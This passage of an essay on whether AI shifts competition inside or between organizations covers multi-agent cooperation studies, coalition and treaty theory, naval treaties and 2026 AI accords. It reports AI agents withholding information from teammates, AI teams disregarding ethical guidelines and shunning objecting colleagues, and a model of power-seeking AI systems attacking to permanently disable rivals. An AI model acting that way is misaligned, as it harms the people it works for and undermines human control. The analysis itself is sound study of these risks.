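After the owners merge, the parent's agents still have to cooperate. Wei Dai assumes that they will, but copying a model doesn't ensure it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of one model in a simple simulated workplace and told them to maximize the group's total revenue. To finish its tasks, each agent needed information that other agents held. Sharing carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. A fixed program that always asked for information, shared it and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

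The table gives the results for four of the eight models as a percentage of that program's score. Yadav and colleagues also automated either the requests or the sharing to find out where the agents went wrong.

| Model | Agents did everything | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
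| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when a program answered its requests, so it understood the work. It did badly when it had to answer other agents' requests, and often withheld information it could have sent at no loss to itself. A small bonus for sharing greatly improved the results of models that withheld information. An owner can therefore fix some internal conflicts with a small incentive, but has to notice them first. All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

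Agents can also lose sight of the common goal because each has only part of the job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude model with teams of copies in different roles, such as manager, cost analyst and web searcher. The teams produced better business proposals but followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines less closely. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single model's.

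Agents with narrow tasks tended to ignore a project's ethics. When other agents objected, their colleagues sometimes stopped emailing them. A parent company's rule against undercutting sister firms might be ignored in the same way if it appeared only in the top agent's instructions.

Better models may solve much of this. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost closed in the consulting tasks and a hospital task, but stayed the same in a news recommendation task. The teams with the worst ethics scores often did best for the client, so the results aren't evidence that large AI-run companies would be unprofitable.

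### The cost of working in a team

Agents with the same goal still have to exchange information and combine their work. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of Qwen2.5-72B copies took a multiple-choice abstract algebra test. Teams of two scored 61%, teams of four scored 73% and teams of eight scored 65%. The test fits on one page, so a large team has little useful work to divide, but agents have also struggled with larger tasks. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gave each agent only part of the information needed to solve a problem. Even the strongest model failed nearly two thirds of the time, and all the models did worse as the number of agents grew.

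These agents had no conflicting interests, so their difficulties fall outside Wei Dai's argument, which is about the problems caused by people wanting different things. Even without those problems, complexity could still limit a company's size.

Better organization reduces the problem. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (2026) designed a separate hierarchy for each task, based on which jobs could run in parallel and which had to wait for others. Teams organized this way scored 64% higher on average than teams using four earlier methods. When language models designed the hierarchies, the improvement was 44%. An AI-run company could reorganize itself for every project, which would exhaust a human workforce.

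None of these experiments put the same agents under separate owners and measured how hard it was for them to cooperate by contract. They show that coordination inside an organization can be difficult, but not that coordination through the market is easier. Separately owned agents would presumably face the same difficulties, and would also have reasons to mislead each other. Among rivals, the case for larger organizations is therefore somewhat stronger, because a parent company can change its agents' instructions while independent firms have to negotiate. The case for small firms looks better where companies buy standard services that are easy to check.

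### Shared mistakes

A company run entirely by copies of one model is easier to coordinate, but the copies may all be wrong at the same time. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how well AI models could work out what a teammate wanted or believed. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of a model all misread the same teammate dropped only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have dropped from 3.4% to 0.15%.

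Whether shared errors do harm depends on how the agents' work is combined. Suppose two agents each make a mistake 20% of the time. If one checks the other, a problem gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always err together. But if a job needs both agents to be right, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and only 20% with shared ones. A company made of copies should therefore worry most about shared errors in its review and backup systems.

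Coase argued that managers' mistakes help limit a company's size. If one model sets prices for four delivery firms owned by the same parent, a pricing error costs the parent four times as much as it would cost one firm. An owner might therefore keep some businesses separate or run them on different models.

Separate companies wouldn't spread the risk very well either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models. A market of independent firms would probably use a handful of similar models, so shared mistakes are a weaker argument for small firms than they first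 appear.

### What would settle the question

Some of the evidence should eventually show up in ordinary business statistics:

| What to measure | If AI helps more inside organizations | If AI helps more between them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of the typical owner's businesses combined | Rise | Stay level or fall |
| Share of work bought from outsiders | Falls | Rises |
| Mergers between rivals | Increase | Stay level or fall |
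| Cost of adding one more supplier | Still rises with the number of suppliers | Stays about the same |

The last row is one of Klein and Wieczorek's own predictions. Employee count, the usual measure of a company's size, would be misleading because an AI-run company might have no employees. Counting legally separate firms would also be misleading, because one owner could run a thousand of them from the same set of instructions.

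Merger rates can also rise when AI hasn't made large companies any easier to manage. The American iron pipe makers merged after a court banned their cartel, and AI-run rivals could do the same. An owner can also grow by copying a successful firm, which wouldn't appear in merger statistics. A rise in mergers would be better evidence if it were largest in industries that used the most AI and had seen no change in competition law.

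The length of contracts is even harder to interpret. Coase noted that companies sign long contracts partly to avoid the cost of negotiating several short ones. If AI made negotiation almost free, contracts could shrink from a year to an hour. But AI could also make it easier to plan for hundreds of contingencies, which would make ten-year contracts more practical. Either change could help small firms stay independent. What the contracts replace is more informative than how long they last. If a delivery company closes its software department and signs a contract with a supplier, that is evidence of a shift toward the market, regardless of the contract's length.

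Each side could also be right about different activities. The twelve delivery firms might combine into three groups while each group bought more of its software, bookkeeping and customer service from small specialists. Average company size across the city might hardly change, but competition in food delivery would then be among the three groups instead of the twelve firms.

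## Whether a global layer could end the competition above it

Whether the twelve delivery firms stay apart or combine into three groups, each still has rivals. A layer that covered the whole world would leave nobody outside to compete with. The argument that AI could bring this about has four premises:

1. AI makes agreements cheap to write, monitor and enforce.
2. Coalitions therefore grow until they include everyone.
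3. A coalition of everyone has no outside rival.
4. Competition therefore has no higher level to move to.

If all of them are true, upward relocation has an end point.

### Older versions of the argument

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1761) described upward relocation in *A Lasting Peace*, long before economists modeled it. The work summarizes the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation. Rousseau observed that states, unlike the people inside them, live under no common laws. By forming states, people had prevented private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". The proposed remedy was one more layer, a federation that would bind nations as each nation binds its citizens. In a separate judgment on the plan, published after his death, Rousseau doubted that kings would ever accept it.

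Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that the extra layer will come anyway. In his account, states begin as enemies, then accept each other's right to exist, then stop fighting, then defend one another, and finally give a world state the sole right to use organized force. They move through these stages because weapons grow more destructive, so war does them more harm, and because both people and states want others to recognize them as equals. Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within a century.

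Wendt calls the move from voluntary mutual defense to a binding state the most difficult step in his argument. His theory also allows for steps backward, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) replies that a world state is not inevitable, because people can choose otherwise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, the singleton, for a world with a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its supremacy and can control major matters such as taxation and territory. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives as possible examples a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that everybody follows because its followers favor each other. Human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and regional alliances,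 and Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that this trend ends in a singleton. AI, better surveillance and reliable lie detection could help one form, though cryptography could make some kinds harder to establish.

### What cheap agreements leave unsettled

AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but the parties would still have to agree on its terms. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI systems from different developers may have learned different ideas of an acceptable offer. It compares this to experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. If an AI system that had learned to offer 25% met one that rejected anything below 40%, they could end up in a conflict that is bad for both.

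The systems could also start from different beliefs about facts they can't check. For example, one might think its own threat is credible while the other thinks it's a bluff. Developers could train their systems to be compatible, or build one joint system, so the AIs wouldn't need to bargain. But then the developers would have to agree on terms, as owners do in a merger.

Monitoring and enforcement are the more promising uses of AI. An AI inspector could check shipping records and satellite images from every country around the clock, and two programs that read each other's code can sometimes cooperate without a court. But a treaty also needs members, and even perfect enforcement does little to attract them.

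### Why countries stay out

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies treaties that no outside authority can enforce. For example, suppose each of five countries can limit its most dangerous AI projects. A country that does so would lose 4, but its limit would benefit every country, including itself, by 3. A country acting alone would lose 1 overall, so it wouldn't act. If all five limit their projects, each gains 11 overall.

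| Countries that sign | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

With five signatories, a country that leaves gains 12 instead of 11. The other four could threaten to scrap the treaty if anyone left, but doing so would reduce their own gains from 8 to 0, so nobody should believe the threat. A country also does better by leaving when there are four or three signatories. When only two remain, a departure would end the cooperation and leave everyone with nothing, so both stay. The five countries together then gain 22 out of a possible 55.

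Barrett assumes here that every signatory keeps its promises. The treaty still stays small because countries can benefit from it without joining. Better monitoring of members doesn't change that, so easy enforcement doesn't guarantee universal membership.

In this model, large treaties are stable only when they achieve little. Suppose a country that accepts a limit loses 149 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A treaty among 150 countries can hold, because if even one left, the others would gain nothing by keeping it. But each member gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1.

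Lowering the cost of cooperation can shrink a treaty. If limiting its projects cost each country 10 instead of 4, four of the five countries would sign, because three could no longer gain by cooperating on their own. The five countries' total gain would be 20. Cutting the cost from 10 to 4 raises the possible gain from 25 to 55, but the actual gain rises only from 20 to 22 because membership falls from four to two.

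Karp and Simon (2012) showed that these results depend on the formulas economists usually choose. Under more general conditions, a stable coalition can be large even when there is much to gain, and lower costs can increase membership. So Barrett's example shows that cheap agreements don't guarantee universal membership, not that it's impossible.

Penalties for outsiders could also help. In the five-country example, joining always leaves a country 1 worse off than staying out, as long as the others keep cooperating, so a penalty above 1 would bring everyone in. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, and nearly every country has joined. But Barrett adds that the industrial countries had an unusually strong reason to ban ozone-destroying chemicals even without a treaty. The global minimum tax works similarly, because other countries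 can collect the tax that a haven doesn't.

AI might also make the threat to scrap a treaty believable. Four countries could hand the decision to software that would end the treaty if the fifth left, but the fifth could hand its own decision to software that would never sign anything. As with the courier hub, the side that visibly committed first would get its way, but if both committed at once, everyone would lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such commitment races could leave AI systems unable to compromise.

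### Stopping at two or three blocs

Countries that stay out of one coalition may form another. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model in which Barrett's result still holds with two separate agreements if there are many countries. It also explains why the number of coalitions tends to be small. A single coalition must meet three conditions to be stable, including that no member wants to leave. Two coalitions must meet eight, because members must also not want to switch between them, and n coalitions must meet n² + 2n.

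A growing coalition also gives others a reason to unite against it. Rousseau argued that if two or three rulers joined forces to conquer Europe, the rest would combine against them, and the conquerors would quarrel over the spoils. Wendt expects small and middle powers to merge into new great powers if the existing ones refuse to share authority, which might set off arms races. Wendt treats this as pressure toward a world state, but the merging could also stop for a long time with several rival great powers. The number of states has grown greatly since 1945 as empires broke up, so political units don't always get larger.

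Having fewer blocs doesn't guarantee less rivalry. In a simple Tullock contest, where decisiveness (how strongly spending affects the odds) is 1, two equal rivals together spend half the prize. If decisiveness rises to 2 as the contest narrows to two blocs, they spend the entire prize. A bloc that spends 10% more than its rival then has odds of winning of 1.21 to 1 instead of 1.10 to 1. Under Münster's condition, grouping people reduces total conflict only if conflict between groups is less intense than conflict inside them.

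AI could make the contest more decisive by making an early lead permanent. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between attack and defense. They assume that AI systems seek power, that the leader attacks as soon as it can, and that a successful attack permanently disables the target. The leader then wins outright if it can prepare its attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defense.

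Suppose the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defense. If the leader's attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days, only the leader survives. A single top layer could therefore emerge because one side won, without any agreement to stop fighting. Two blocs that expected this would have good reason to put almost all their resources into speed.

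### Can everyone stay inside?

A coalition of everyone has no outside rival, but it could gain one if a member left and rearmed. Wendt notes that a voluntary alliance would have no right to stop that member, which is one reason to expect a world state to replace the alliance. Bostrom points out that a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

AI makes membership harder to define because someone can create a new organization in minutes. A treaty signed by every AI company in January might cover only half the companies by December. To remain universal, the coalition would have to control who can start AI-run organizations, or control something those organizations all need, such as computing power.

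People may also cooperate less when there is no outsider to unite against. Wendt answers that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany today defines itself partly against the Nazi state. The people whose consent the world state needed might still need a common enemy to cooperate, even if AI systems did not.

### Fighting over the top layer

Suppose three blocs each earn $100 billion a year and compete for trade worth another $30 billion. In a simple Tullock contest, they spend a total of $20 billion trying to win it. A world authority then divides the trade among them by a fixed rule, which ends the contest. To pay for its work, the authority collects 20% of each bloc's income, $60 billion in total, and whichever bloc controls the authority decides where this money goes. The blocs now spend a total of $40 billion competing for control.

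Nobody competes with the authority from outside, but rivalry has doubled. In this example, the authority reduces total rivalry only if it collects less than 10% of the blocs' income. Competition can therefore continue even when it has no higher level to move to, because the same rivals can compete inside the new layer.

A bloc that expects to lose control of the authority may try to leave. If the authority has enough force to stop it from leaving, losing control becomes more dangerous, so every bloc has more reason to fight for control. Wendt accepts that a despotic world state would be unstable. But Bostrom points out that surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress all internal challenges and last forever.

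### Errors without rivals

The economist Robin Hanson worries less about fights over the top layer than about the absence of competition. Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias answers an essay by the writer Scott Alexander, who fears that competition will eventually force people to give up everything they value and hopes that a friendly superintelligence will end it. Hanson accepts that competition and cooperation are often nested, so the disagreement is about the outermost system. Hanson argues that competition has so far been the only robust cure for "system rot and suicide" at the largest scales. A single global system might also forbid expansion into space because it couldn't control distant settlements.

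Bostrom lists ways other states limit the damage when one state fails. They can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have none of these checks.

Hanson's historical evidence comes mostly from contests among large numbers of organisms, firms and cultures. Selection among three long-lived blocs would be weak, but reformers need only one working example in another bloc to copy. Going from three blocs to one may therefore still remove an important check.

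Whether several independent blocs are safer than one global layer depends on how far the damage from a bad decision spreads. Suppose each decision-maker at the top has a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous AI policy. With three independent blocs, the chance that all three adopt one is only 0.1%, and otherwise at least one bloc remains to help the others recover. But the chance that at least one bloc adopts one is 27%, so a single global layer with a 10% risk is safer if one disaster would ruin the whole world, as an engineered pandemic might. Three blocs that relied on similar AI models might also all make the same mistake.

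Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same figure for a different risk. If each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's aims, there is only a 10% chance that a single dominant one would share them. In a large population, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and people could form alliances with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, but acknowledge that a long war among the AIs could kill people who took no part in it.

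### Dividing and limiting its powers

A top layer doesn't have to run everything. Bostrom imagines one that does little more than guarantee security while its inhabitants pursue their own goals. He also suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. That variety would preserve examples for others to copy. Hanson similarly favors small trials of new ideas, though a global authority could stop the trials if it disliked the results.

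Limiting what the authority decides also makes it less valuable to control. If its founding rules fix how to spend 80% of the $60 billion, only $12 billion is left to fight over, and the three blocs spend $8 billion on the fight, less than the $20 billion they spent before the authority existed. A limit only helps if the winning bloc can't repeal it, which is why constitutions usually make such rules harder to change than ordinary laws.

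Dividing the authority's powers among a council, a court and an inspectorate also makes a complete takeover less likely, because a bloc that captures the inspectorate still can't collect taxes. But each new body attracts lobbying of its own.

A right to leave limits what the winner can take. If leaving would cost each bloc $5 billion, a bloc will leave rather than let the authority take more. The authority can then collect at most $15 billion from all three, and the contest to control it costs at most $10 billion. However, easy exit also brings back Barrett's problem, since countries can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. A long notice period is a compromise, because it gives the remaining members time to respond before the departing member's obligations end.

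### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a narrow scope and let a country withdraw after giving notice. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had been building or planning battleships that they could hardly afford after the First World War. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped dozens of ships, some unfinished.

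The treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster than battleships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit their number. All five navies soon built cruisers up to these limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap, mainly because Britain and the United States wanted different kinds of cruiser.

In 1930 the London Naval Treaty limited the United States to eighteen cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain to fifteen and Japan to twelve, the number Japan had already built or begun. France and Italy didn't accept these limits. Japan then designed large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which it later replaced with 8-inch guns. The United States and Britain built large cruisers with 6-inch guns. The treaty also exempted most warships under 600 tons, and Japan responded by building some so heavily armed for their size that one capsized in rough seas in 1934.

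This is sideways relocation, but total rivalry probably fell for a while. American naval spending in 1925 was roughly half its 1921 level. Some of that drop came from demobilization after the war, but cruisers also cost much less than battleships, so the new contest was cheaper than the one the treaty had stopped.

The treaty required two years' notice to leave. Japan, which resented its smaller allowance, gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the treaty at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size. The notice period warned the other navies, but no authority above the five signatories could make Japan stay.

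Battleships were also unusually easy to monitor, because each took years to build in a large shipyard. Large AI data centers are visible too, but inspectors can't use satellites to count copies of a model or detect improvements to its software. A treaty that limited data centers might therefore move competition toward getting more out of each chip.

### AI agreements in late 2026

No existing AI agreement is close to being a global layer. Each of the main measures covers some of the rivals or only part of what they compete over:

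| Measure | Whom it covers | Rivalry it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | How fast they build stronger models, and competition with everyone else |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Competition with the United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet, and states if they adopt rules | Weapons building in the meantime, and other military uses of AI |
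| US chip controls | Suppliers of advanced AI chips and their customers | Chinese chipmaking, better software, and the contest between the two countries |
| UN call for a global framework | Nobody yet | All of it, until countries agree on a text |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A blunter summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reads, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

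On December 3 the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed that by the end of January each should have minimum internal standards and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

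The accord might stop the companies from neglecting safety to compete. But each company chooses its own auditor and may prefer a lenient one, and none of the dated commitments limits how quickly it can build a stronger model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Legal force would make the accord harder for the six companies to abandon, but it still wouldn't bind their competitors in China.

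Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of November 9. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the call's text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The call remains open to new signers.

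Signers of the Paris Call promise shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed both the call and the White House accord, and no Chinese company signed either.

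States also compete directly in weapons. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on November 21 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts' deadline.

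The American chip controls are one country's restrictions on what companies may supply, not an agreement between rivals. They are meant to weaken another country's position, so this layer serves the competition above it. The controls have also led to sideways relocation, with Chinese AI companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips using them in data centers abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule closes off this workaround, but it also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

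Only the UN proposal would cover the whole world. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Both the United States and China would need to join, and in Barrett's terms each would have to lose more by staying out than it gained. Control over chips gives the United States a way to penalize countries that stay out, but so far it has used that control to stay ahead of China and has not offered access to chips in return for joining a treaty.
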